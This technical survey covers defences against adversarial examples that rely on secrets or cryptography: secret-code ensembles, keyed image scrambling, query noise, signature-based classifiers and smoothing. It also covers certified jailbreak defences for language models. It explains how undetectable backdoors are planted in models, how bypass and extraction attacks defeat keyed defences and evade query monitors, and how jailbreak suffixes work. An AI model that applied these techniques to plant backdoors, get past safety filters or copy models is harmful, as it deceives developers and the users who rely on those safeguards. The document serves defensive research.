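A certificate that rests on sound arithmetic and unpredictable noise remains true when an attacker gets the weights. Other defences work only while the attacker lacks certain information. Most of these have only experimental support, but *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) proposes one backed by a theorem.

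Their defence runs on a server that either returns only a class label or declines to answer. The attacker knows the training data, the training program and the design of the system, but not the random bits the server drew when it built the classifier. The attacker starts from a picture that the server classifies correctly, and wins by finding a small change that makes the server return a different class. Declining to answer counts as a success for the defender, so the theorem does not help a user who needs an answer.

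### A classifier built on a secret code

The server first fills a table with random signs. Each class has a row, and each column describes a network that the server will train. For four classes and six networks, the table might look like this:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| gibbon | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| dog | + | − | + | + | + | − |
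| cat | − | − | − | + | + | + |

Network 1 learns to tell pandas and dogs from gibbons and cats, network 2 learns to tell pandas and gibbons from dogs and cats, and so on. Each class has a codeword, which is the row of signs the networks should output for it. To classify a picture, the server runs all the networks and picks the class whose codeword is nearest to the row of signs they output.

Suppose the server tolerates one mismatch. If the networks answer + + − + − +, only the last sign differs from the panda row, so the server returns "panda". If the answers differ from every row in at least two places, it abstains. An attacker who wants "gibbon" must flip at least three of the four answers where the panda and gibbon rows differ, without knowing which four they are or which question each network answers.

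In general there are M networks, and the server answers only if fewer than rM of their answers differ from the nearest codeword. The fraction r must exceed a single network's error rate on ordinary pictures, or the server will abstain too often. Shi and colleagues note that training on adversarial examples is poorly suited to this design because it makes each network less accurate on ordinary pictures, which requires a larger r.

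### The assumption and the bound

Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a panda to be classified as a gibbon. A single network has opposite signs for these two classes and random signs for all the others. The attacker chooses a change to the picture without querying this network. The change fails to flip the network's answer with some probability δ, taken over the random signs. The proof starts by assuming that no allowed change makes δ very small. Formally, δ may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but for every positive c it must eventually be at least 1/Nᶜ.

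Shi and colleagues then argue that anyone who could attack the whole system could also attack such a network. The data and the training program are public, so an attacker facing one unseen network can train the other M − 1 and run the attack on those. If the missing network almost never affects the answers to the attack's queries, the attack produces the same change as it would against the full system. A change that fools the full system has to flip the outputs of nearly all the networks that separate the two classes. The unseen network was drawn the same way as the others, so the change will probably flip its output too, which the assumption rules out.

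The bound itself comes from counting mismatches. In about half the columns, pandas and gibbons have the same sign, and Shi and colleagues allow the attacker a matching answer there every time. In the other half the attacker needs a flip and fails with probability at least δ. Each answer therefore differs from the gibbon codeword with probability at least δ/2. With δ = 0.3 and 200 networks, that makes at least 30 mismatches on average, while r = 0.05 allows fewer than 10. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such a count strays from its average, puts the attacker's chance of success at no more than

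exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

| Networks (M) | Published bound | Bound for any of nine wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | no guarantee |
| 200 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2 in a billion | 2 in 100 million |

The last column corrects the final bound, which omits a factor of N − 1 that appears in the proof. The factor is needed because an attacker who accepts any wrong class has N − 1 targets. The omission matters little because Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. For 200 networks, the Chernoff bound, a sharper inequality of the same kind, gives a chance below 1 in 25,000 for each target class.

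### What the attacker can learn from queries

In the theorem, the attacker gets one round of queries and must choose them all before seeing any answers. Shi and colleagues calculate that any one network is extremely unlikely to affect the answer to a query. With ten classes, 200 networks and r = 0.05, their formula gives a probability below 10⁻⁴² per query, so even a huge number of queries would reveal practically nothing about any single column.

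That figure cannot be right for every query. The calculation treats the networks' answers as coin tosses unrelated to the codewords, although the server trains the networks to reproduce those codewords. If each of the 200 networks is wrong 5% of the time on a slightly blurred panda, then about one time in eight, 199 of them produce exactly nine mismatches, and the last network's answer determines whether the server answers or abstains. An attacker can look for such pictures by experimenting on an ensemble they train themselves.

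A cruder argument avoids the problem by counting the possible answers. With ten classes and the option to abstain, each query has 11 possible answers, so Q queries have at most 11^Q possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads the attacker to one particular change. Multiplying the bound for a single change by 11^Q therefore covers every case, even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. With 1,000 networks and the sharper inequality, this keeps the attacker's chance below 1% for 18 queries. Covering 10,000 queries this way would take about 470,000 networks. More queries may well be safe, but this argument doesn't prove it.

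Shi and colleagues tested several rounds of queries only by experiment. They attacked ensembles for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Over ten rounds, their program queried the server and trained a substitute, a network of the attacker's own that imitates the target. It then computed a change that fools the substitute and tried it on the server. They present the results as curves, without exact figures, and conclude that the ensemble resists this attack well when r is small. The attack was mild because the substitute had only two layers and the program computed each change in a single step. They also left out attacks that follow the boundary between two classes with 10,000 or more adaptive queries.

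Shi and colleagues tested the assumption about δ and found that it did not always hold. They trained 40 randomly labelled networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value, computed on an ordinary ten-class network. Enough networks kept their answer for most pairs of classes, but many pictures were vulnerable when the target was "frog", apparently because the networks learn to recognise frogs separately whichever group they are in. If δ falls to 0.1 for such a picture, then δ/2 equals r and the bound guarantees nothing, however many networks the server uses. A stronger attack could lower δ for other pairs too, because an experiment with two known attacks can only show that δ is no larger than the value measured.

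### Once the attacker has the networks

If the networks leak, the code leaks with them, because running a network on a few known pandas shows which sign it has for pandas. The theorem then no longer applies, because its probability is taken over random signs that are independent of the attacker's change. An attacker who has the networks can fit the change to them, pushing the picture in whatever direction makes the most answers match the gibbon row. The proof does not limit how often this succeeds.

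With only ten classes, keeping the code secret may make little difference. Ten classes can be split into two groups in only 511 ways, and in the theory, training on the same labels always gives the same network, so an attacker could train all 511. If some change to the input flips nearly every network that separates pandas from gibbons, the attacker can find it without knowing the code. If no such change exists, a server could use all 511 networks and publish them, since every change would leave too many mismatches. Secrecy matters more when there are hundreds of classes and nobody can train every possible network.

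### Scrambling pictures with a key

Most defences in this family use a single network and scramble its input. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, the system divides a picture into small blocks and uses a secret key to change every block in the same way, by reordering its numbers, flipping their bits or encrypting them. The network is trained and used only on scrambled pictures. A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours contains 48 numbers, which can be arranged in about 10⁶¹ different orders, too many for anyone to try them all.

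The attacker in this work may have the model's weights but not the key, and so attacks using a wrong key. Under such an attack, the encrypted model classified 91.48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.30% of unaltered images. No certified defence comes close to these figures, but they are results for particular attacks, with no proof that the defence withstands others.

An earlier design shuffled the pixels across the whole picture, which destroys much of the information a network needs. In *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) measured an error rate of 47% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures with one network using shuffled pixels and 39% with 25 such networks, compared with 21% without the defence. They also denied the attacker access to the system's internals, warning that an attacker with access might bypass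 the keyed step by substituting another.

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, built an attack that does this. The attacker puts a new network in front of the stolen classifier, which expects scrambled pictures, and trains only the new network, on public data, until the two together classify ordinary pictures correctly. A standard white-box attack on the combination then produces a changed picture, which the attacker sends to the real system. The attacker never finds the key or runs the secret transformation. Rusu and colleagues report that this broke an existing key-based defence that people had assumed was robust.

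They also proposed a harder transformation. For each picture, the system trains a tiny network to reproduce the picture's colours from the pixel positions, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. The secret is a 64-bit seed that fixes the tiny network's starting weights and the order of the pixels in training. This transformation hindered the bypass attack, which still found more adversarial examples than the other methods they tried. They do not claim that the classifier is robust.

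Some of the developers of block-wise scrambling now accept that adaptive attacks can get around it. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, list only 10% accuracy on ImageNet for the older defence when the attacker prepares a model with a guessed key. Their replacement starts from a public network and retrains only the first layer, which processes the image in small patches, and the last layer, which picks the class. It keeps 71% accuracy under an attack that uses a guessed key. But both retrained layers must now be secret along with the key, whereas the older defence let the attacker see all the weights.

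### When some of the keys leak

Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024), in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured what happens when keys become known. Their system has four vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches before analysing it. Each has its own key for shuffling the numbers within a patch. For every query, the system averages the outputs of three or four networks chosen at random. They attacked it on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-based method that could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps.

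| Keys the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| none | 98.22% |
| one of four | 95.65% |
| two of four | 27.86% |
| all four | 0.26% |

One leaked key does little damage because changes that fool one of these networks rarely fool another with a different key, so the other networks outweigh the fooled one when their outputs are averaged. Two leaked keys are enough to break the system for most pictures. Spreading the secret over several keys therefore gives the system some tolerance for a leak, provided that the keys don't leak together, as four keys in the same configuration file probably would.

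The result with no leaked keys is less impressive than it looks. The attack did not lower accuracy from the 98.20% measured on unaltered pictures, which suggests that the attack was badly aimed. The four standard attacks in the study did not include the bypass attack.

Another test shows how little the scrambling changes the network itself. Iijima and colleagues ran the Square attack, which needs only queries. It changes random square regions of a picture and keeps the changes that lower the score of the correct class. A single transformer with a secret key ended at 0.43% accuracy, compared with 0.85% for an ordinary one. This result is expected because the first step of a vision transformer multiplies the numbers in each patch by a matrix, so shuffling the numbers first has the same effect as reordering the columns of the matrix. To an attacker who can only send queries, the "encrypted"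 network is an ordinary vision transformer with the same kind of adversarial examples.

Choosing among the four networks at random raised accuracy under the Square attack to 76.5%, while always averaging all four gave only 1.5%. But with four networks there are just five possible combinations. An attacker who sends the same picture a few dozen times will probably see the output of all five and can average them. The result should be close to the fixed average, which the attack defeats.

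### Noise that misleads attackers who send queries

Another group of defences adds a little noise each time the model answers a query, to mislead attackers who rely on queries. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds it to the image and runs the network once. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the values inside the network, and *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) adds it to the probabilities the network returns. Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but much more of it, and takes a vote over many noisy runs. Qin and colleagues regard that vote as a weakness for their purpose, because it gives the attacker steadier answers.

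Many query attacks estimate which direction to move by comparing the score at the current picture with the score a small step μ away. Suppose the score rises by exactly the length of the step, so with μ = 0.001 the attacker is looking for a difference of 0.001. If the defender's noise moves each score by about ν = 0.02, the difference between two scores varies by about 0.028, which hides the signal. The attacker can average about 800 pairs of queries to bring the variation down to the size of the signal, or take a step of 0.05, where a single pair will usually give the right direction.

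The ratio ν/μ is also central to the theory of Qin and colleagues. They prove that an upper limit on the attacker's remaining error grows with this ratio and conclude that more noise gives a better defence. But an upper limit guarantees only that the attack makes at least a certain amount of progress. The attack could get much further, so a looser limit proves nothing about safety. A second theorem covers attacks that try random changes and keep the ones that help. It puts an upper limit on how often the noise misleads such an attacker, which again limits how effective the defence can be. Their experiments do support the conclusion that larger ratios slow attacks down, and they acknowledge that attackers can choose larger steps, though very large ones make the estimates worse.

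Nguyen and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function near the picture and derive how likely the noise is to mislead an attacker. Their result depends on the same ratio and on how sensitive the network is at the layer that receives the noise. They also assume that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output, and point out that every adversarial example for the original network is therefore one for the noisy network too. The noise makes these examples harder to find, but an attacker with the weights can switch it off, attack the original network in the ordinary way and submit the result.

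Averaging repeated queries works even when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues tested the Square attack on VGG19, a CIFAR-10 network, with 10,000 queries per picture. The attacker used them either for 10,000 separate steps or for 1,000 steps with ten repetitions each.

| Where the defender adds noise | Accuracy, no repetition | Accuracy, ten repetitions |
|---|---|---|
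| to the picture | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| inside the network | 58.4% | 23.1% |

Qin and colleagues also limited the Square attack to 10,000 queries. Repeating each query ten times reduced the share of failed attacks from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. But for two methods that estimate gradients, repetition slightly raised the failure rate on ImageNet, because it left the attacker fewer queries for actual steps.

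Park and colleagues argue that averaging reduces the noise slowly, since the variance falls only in proportion to the number of queries. They add that some error remains even on average, because the attacker's formula takes the logarithm of a noisy probability. An attacker can avoid this error by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Park and colleagues also use a step of only 0.0001 in their tests, which makes the noise look especially effective.

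### An attack with a guaranteed chance of success

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, used the mathematics of randomized smoothing to certify an attack. Their attacker adds noise to a changed picture, sends many noisy copies to the target and counts the wrong answers. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which smoothing uses to certify a correct answer, then gives a lower limit on the probability that the target will misclassify another noisy copy.

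The attacker next moves the centre of the noise back towards the original picture to make the change less visible. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, a proven success rate of at least p₁ at the old centre guarantees a rate of at least p at every new centre within a distance of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

With σ = 0.025, an attacker who has established a rate of 90% and will accept 10% can move by 0.064 without another query. The attacker then measures the rate again and repeats the procedure until it reaches the chosen minimum.

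Noise in the defence does not disrupt this attack, because the measured success rate already includes the noise's effect. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to each picture. It cut the average success rate of ordinary query attacks from 92% to 30% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 25% on ImageNet, but their own attack succeeded on 93% and 99% of pictures respectively. On ImageNet, their attack needed about 150 or 600 queries per picture, depending on the version, and the defender's noise made its changes to the pictures slightly smaller. The attack also escaped Blacklight, a program that looks for suspiciously similar queries and caught nearly all of the ordinary attacks.

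The guarantee is weaker than those success rates suggest. The default minimum is 10% per noisy copy, so the attacker may have to try several. The attack also minimises the size of the change but sets no limit on it. Against the noise defence on ImageNet, the changes had an average length of about 14 in one version and 32 in the other, or roughly 9 and 21 brightness steps for every value in the picture. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover changes that large, so both guarantees can hold for the same classifier.

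### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can get around a secret without the exact weights by collecting a server's answers to many pictures and training a copy that behaves similarly. This also works when the server scrambles pictures with a secret key, because the copy learns directly from ordinary pictures and the final answers, which already include the key's effect. The attacker can then run white-box attacks on the copy and try the results on the original.

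In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) studied how far a server can prevent such copying. Their attacker has unlabelled pictures of the kind the target was trained on and receives a probability for every class. The server distorts these probabilities to mislead a copy without changing the top class, so honest users who read only the label are unaffected. Copies trained on the distorted probabilities lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and 30 points on CIFAR-10.

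The attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels alone. Ullah and Khojasteh confirm that this works as well as it would against an undefended server. On CIFAR-10, a copy trained this way scored almost 30 points higher than one trained on the distorted probabilities. They accept this because their defence aims to remove the extra value of the probabilities. But it is a problem for a defence that has to keep its model hidden, because any useful service has to return labels. As an example of how large such efforts can be, they cite a campaign to copy Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic said used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

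It is less certain how well attacks on a copy would transfer to these defences. Qin and colleagues leave such attacks out, arguing that outsiders rarely have the target's training data, and Nguyen and colleagues leave them for future work. MaungMaung and colleagues did test them, with an attacker who prepared up to five models with guessed keys and looked for changes that worked on all of them. The success rate rose from 8% with one model to 15% with five, for changes of up to about 4 brightness steps per value. These rates are low, but they rise with effort, and the attacker did not use the server's answers to improve the models.

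### Changing the key after a leak

Proponents reply that a defence may rely on a secret key because a key, unlike a whole model, is easy to replace. This is true of a signing key, but much less true of a key that a network was trained to use.

The amount of retraining needed to change the key depends on how much of the network the key affects. In the block-wise defence, a new key means retraining the model. In the ensemble of Shi and colleagues, a new code means retraining every network, so the bound of 2 in a billion requires a thousand training runs each time. MaungMaung and colleagues sharply reduced the retraining needed. Their two secret layers contain roughly 0.9 million of the network's 21 million parameters, and one pass through the ImageNet training pictures is enough to fit them to a new key, which an operator could do every week. However, the defence permanently lowers accuracy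 on unaltered pictures from 80% to 72%.

A new key must also stop an attacker who still has the old one. The old key is a wrong key for the new system, so experiments with guessed keys show roughly how much changing the key would help. An attack using a guessed key reduced the older block-wise defence to 10% accuracy on ImageNet, so changing the key would hardly have helped. The defence with retrained layers kept 71% accuracy when attacked with a guessed key, so changing the key looks worthwhile there, at least against the attacks tested so far.

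The operator also has to notice the leak. Copying a key or a file of weights leaves the original in place, and attacks that use the copy may look like ordinary traffic. Changing keys on a schedule limits the damage, but it doesn't stop attackers who don't need the key. The bypass attack needs only the current weights, and a patient attacker with query access can start copying the model again after every change.

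## Guarantees that rest on cryptography

Some proofs about classifiers rely on the key of a digital signature scheme to make harmful inputs infeasible to find. A defender can replace this key without retraining the network.

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature scheme consists of three programs. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, the second signs messages with the signing key, and the third checks signatures with the verification key.

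A signature scheme is secure if an attacker with limited computing power, who may request signatures on any messages, has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on another message. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes they do.

### A classifier that checks signatures

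Garg and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier h, which has an error rate of α and which small changes can fool. In the simplest version of their defence, one key pair serves all inputs, so the learner needs the verification key as well as the training examples. Learning theory normally allows only the examples, so the full construction attaches a new key to every input:

1. Draw a picture and its label.
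2. Generate a new signing key and verification key.
3. Sign the picture.
4. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover the key even after many bits have changed.
5. Combine the picture, the signature and the encoded key into one input.

The classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier returns h's answer for the picture. Otherwise, it rejects the input.

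The error-correcting code stops attackers from signing an altered picture with their own key and swapping in the matching verification key. Suppose the verification key has 256 bits, a signature has 512, and the code repeats each key bit 5,001 times. An attacker must then flip at least 2,501 copies to change one decoded bit. An attacker who may change only 2,500 bits of the input therefore can't replace the key and needs a signature for the altered picture that is valid under the original key. With unlimited computing power, the attacker could find such a signature, insert it with at most 512 changes, and have at least 1,988 left for the picture.

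In the proof, an attack can succeed in two ways. If h is wrong on the original picture, which happens with probability α, the attacker succeeds without doing anything. Otherwise, the attacker must alter the picture and supply a valid signature under the original key, which is a forgery. Forgeries succeed with only negligible probability, so the error rate under attack is at most α plus a negligible amount.

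The operator can publish the whole classifier because it contains no secret. In the full construction, even the verification key arrives with the input. The signing key belongs to whoever produces the input, such as the owner of a camera, who can delete the key after signing. A leaked signing key puts only one picture at risk in the full construction, but in the simplest version it exposes every picture until the producer changes the key.

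As in the defence of Shi and colleagues, a rejection does not count as a success for the attacker, and anyone can force one by changing a single bit of the picture. Garg and colleagues also describe a classifier that never rejects. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 carry copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1, or spoil more copies than it is allowed to change to turn a 1 into a 0. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make this classifier wrong half the time. But the label depends only on whether the signature is valid, so this learning problem is unlikely to arise in practice.

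The theorem probably has to rely on an unproven assumption. Garg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a classifier can resist attackers with realistic computing power noticeably better than attackers with unlimited computing power only if some problems in NP are hard even on average. Proving such a guarantee without assumptions would therefore prove that P ≠ NP.

### Signed photographs

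Photographs do not normally carry digital signatures, but a camera could add them. A classifier could then detect any change to a file after signing, but it would also reject files that somebody had harmlessly cropped or compressed. A signature protects only the file, so the camera would also sign a picture of a road sign with a misleading sticker on it.

Garg and colleagues hope that computational hardness could also protect ordinary image recognition, because the number of possible changes grows exponentially with the size of the input. But that number grows just as fast for undefended networks, which attackers usually fool, so any hardness would probably have to come from the design.

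*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) raises another difficulty. Proofs about robustness usually assume that everyone knows in advance how to measure the size of a change. Shifting a photograph slightly is barely visible but can change most of its pixel values. The signature construction is especially sensitive to the choice of measure because the encoded key means nothing to a human viewer, and an attacker who is allowed to replace the whole key can sign any altered picture.

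### When the maker of the model holds the key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to attack classifiers. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company use a secret key to reverse the decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

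A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for inspectors who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for inspectors who have the model's full description, including its weights. Both terms here describe the access of the inspector, not of the attacker, who made the model and knows everything about it.

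The signature backdoor works with any classifier. The maker adds a signature check to the model and reserves part of the input for a signature and one bit for the desired answer. If the signature is valid, the model returns that answer; otherwise it behaves normally. In a photograph, the maker could hide a 512-bit signature and the answer in the last bit of each of 513 brightness values. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, this changes the picture by at most √513/255 (about 0.09) in Euclidean length, less than the small certified radius of 0.14.

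An inspector who can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing a valid signature, so the backdoor is black-box undetectable. Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check but still can't trigger the backdoor. Even seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one.

The white-box theorem covers random Fourier features, a method for training networks with one hidden layer. The maker draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The answer is the sign of

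Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a vector of random weights and bᵢ a random shift. An honest maker draws the entries of gᵢ from a standard bell curve. A dishonest maker chooses a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn and reverses its sign. If three units contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 to the sum, they now contribute −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, and the answer flips.

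Telling the backdoored weights from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography also rests on the assumption that these problems are hard. The theorem applies even if the inspector has the training data and sees the random numbers the maker used. The maker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with those numbers, so a zero-knowledge proof of honest training would miss the backdoor unless it also covered how the maker generated those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers instead. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get s, and can then use the backdoor too.

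| Training method | Inspection the backdoor withstands | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| any | queries only | one-way functions exist |
| random Fourier features | weights and training data | certain lattice problems are hard |
| one hidden layer of random ReLU units | weights and training data | finding a hidden clique in a random network is hard |

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution.

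### What a certifier has to refuse

Suppose a training method has a white-box undetectable backdoor that works at every input, with triggers no longer than r. Suppose also that an efficient, sound certifier reads a network's weights and tries to certify its answers at radius r. On a backdoored network, the certifier must refuse at every input, because a change of size at most r can alter the network's answer there.

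If the certifier certified even 1% of test inputs on honest networks, an inspector could run it on 1,000 inputs. An honest network would almost certainly get at least one certificate, and a backdoored one would get none. This would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption that the backdoor is undetectable. The certifier must therefore fail to certify nearly every input on honest networks too, even if their answers are robust.

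Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness, and that this applies to any robust training method, including future ones. This is true for certifiers that only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with every training method. For certifiers that read the weights, the conclusion applies only to methods that have a white-box undetectable backdoor.

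For other methods, the same argument helps the defender. If an efficient, sound certifier regularly certifies the networks a method produces at radius r, it can also be used to test for backdoors. A backdoor that works at every input with triggers shorter than r would remove all of a network's certificates at that radius, so it could not be white-box undetectable. This applies to the large Lipschitz networks, for example. A backdoor could still go undetected if it worked only at inputs the certifier already fails to certify.

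Honest networks with random Fourier features are probably not robust at the relevant distance either. The trigger s has length 2d^(1/(2c)), where d is the number of inputs and c is a whole number that the maker chooses, so it is always longer than 2. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, c = 2 gives a trigger that changes 388 of them and has a length of about 39. Even a random move of length 1 shifts each cosine by roughly a full turn. Averaged over such moves, the network's score shrinks to about three billionths of its original value. Unless the scores near that input are all tiny, some of these moves must reverse the answer. It would then be correct to deny the honest network a certificate as well.

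*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) confirms that an attacker without the key can outperform this backdoor. The theorem still proves that a maker can hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights, but it does not provide a robust network that no efficient certifier can recognise as robust.

### Later backdoors

Obfuscation could in principle provide such a network. It rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses it to build backdoors that are undetectable even with white-box access, provided that honest makers obfuscate their models too. Obfuscating a robust network leaves its answers unchanged, so the honest network can be robust even though no efficient certifier that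 sees only the obfuscated version can certify it. An honest maker could get around this by disclosing the original network and showing how the obfuscation produced the published one. Obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use.

Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The maker chooses the matrix together with a secret vector z, so that adding z to any input leaves the output almost unchanged. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling this matrix from one without a backdoor. The backdoor makes the network treat very different inputs alike, so it does not make any certificate false.

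Two papers from May 2026 present backdoors for practical image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends one of the 2022 white-box constructions to pre-trained networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* targets modern classifiers, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, its evidence that the backdoor survives defences is experimental.

People who can only poison the training data are more limited than the model's maker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. An attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from those examples. If training can learn the rule, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, which may be difficult.

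### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

Randomized smoothing avoids the obstacle because its certificates apply to the vote over noisy copies of a picture, and the smoothing theorem holds for any base model. Noise with σ = 0.25 scrambles the last bits of the picture, so practically no noisy copy contains a valid signature. A base model with the signature backdoor therefore gets the same votes as one without it, and the certificates are true for both. The backdoor still works for anyone who runs the base model directly on a picture.

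Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar repair for models that return a score between −1 and 1. The defender averages the score over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for any model, this average changes by at most about 3.8/σ per unit of distance between inputs. Their proof omits a term, but the bound is correct, and a direct calculation improves it to 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.8 therefore cannot fall to zero within a distance of 0.5 from the input.

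Goldwasser and colleagues' proof that the averaged model stays accurate also assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region and that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Averaging then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the mean error. This bound is weak for pictures with values from 0 to 1. No two such pictures are more than √d apart, so if one should score 1 and another −1, L is at least 2/√d and the bound is at least 4σ. At σ = 0.5, the bound is therefore at least 2, which is the largest error possible. The defender can instead measure the averaged model's accuracy on test data, as Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

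The defender also needs to know roughly how long the triggers are. A maker who knows σ can use longer triggers and add an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise. These lie outside the certified radius, so the certificates are still true.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a maker can run three copies of a network and return the majority answer. Slightly changing any single weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. Someone inspecting the weights could notice the three copies.

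Smoothing fails completely if the supplier has corrupted the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office whose supplier has built in a secret list of people the model must never flag for fraud. If the model also gives the supplier's answer for every noisy copy of a listed person's record, smoothing certifies that answer.

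Their own method queries the model at random points far from the chosen input. Suppose the correct answers follow a straight line, 2x + 1, and the maker has corrupted the model around x = 4. The defender draws two random points, say 7 and 9, gets the answers 15 and 19, and extends the line through them back to 4 to get the correct value, 9. When the model takes many input variables, the defender draws both points on a line through the chosen input, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the whole input space. A model that is accurate on average is probably right at both. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer.

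The defender needs neither the weights nor a way to detect the backdoor, and the defense works even if the maker knows the method in full. But the proofs assume that the correct answers have a simple known structure, such as being close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. In the basic linear version, small errors in the model can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Nobody knows a comparable structure for photographs, so the method does not yet apply to image classifiers.

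## Certificates for language models

The smoothing theorem holds for any base model, so researchers have adapted the idea to large language models. The usual attack on these models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks add a string of apparent gibberish, found by automated search, to the end of a request. Others are fluent text, such as a role-play scenario.

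A certificate for a language model usually covers a safety judgement, such as a detector's verdict that a request is harmful or the model's decision to refuse it. The judgement provably stays the same when an attacker changes up to a stated number of characters or tokens (the words and word fragments the model reads). The defender hides or replaces some tokens at random, because Gaussian noise cannot be added to a word.

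Some of these guarantees cover every change of the stated size, so they also hold against an attacker who has the weights. Others assume that the attack behaves in a certain way, and an attacker may be able to find one that doesn't.

### Checking shortened prompts

Erase-and-Check, a 2023 defence, has a guarantee for harmful requests with a short added ending, and it needs no random noise. As *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) explains, a filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

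The defence runs a filter on the prompt and on the shorter versions made by removing up to d tokens from its end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches such prompts at least as often as the filter catches the original requests, which was 92% or 99% of the time, depending on the filter. An attacker with the weights can look for an ending that fools the filter on the full prompt, but cannot stop the defence from checking the shorter versions.

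Checking more versions also creates more chances to reject a harmless prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erase-and-Check lowered the open model Vicuna's score for following harmless instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%.

### Hiding words at random

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to changes anywhere in the prompt. The base model is a safety detector, a language model instructed to recognise harmful requests. In one version, the program makes many copies of the prompt and hides each token in each copy with probability β. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the base model flags at least a fraction τ of the copies.

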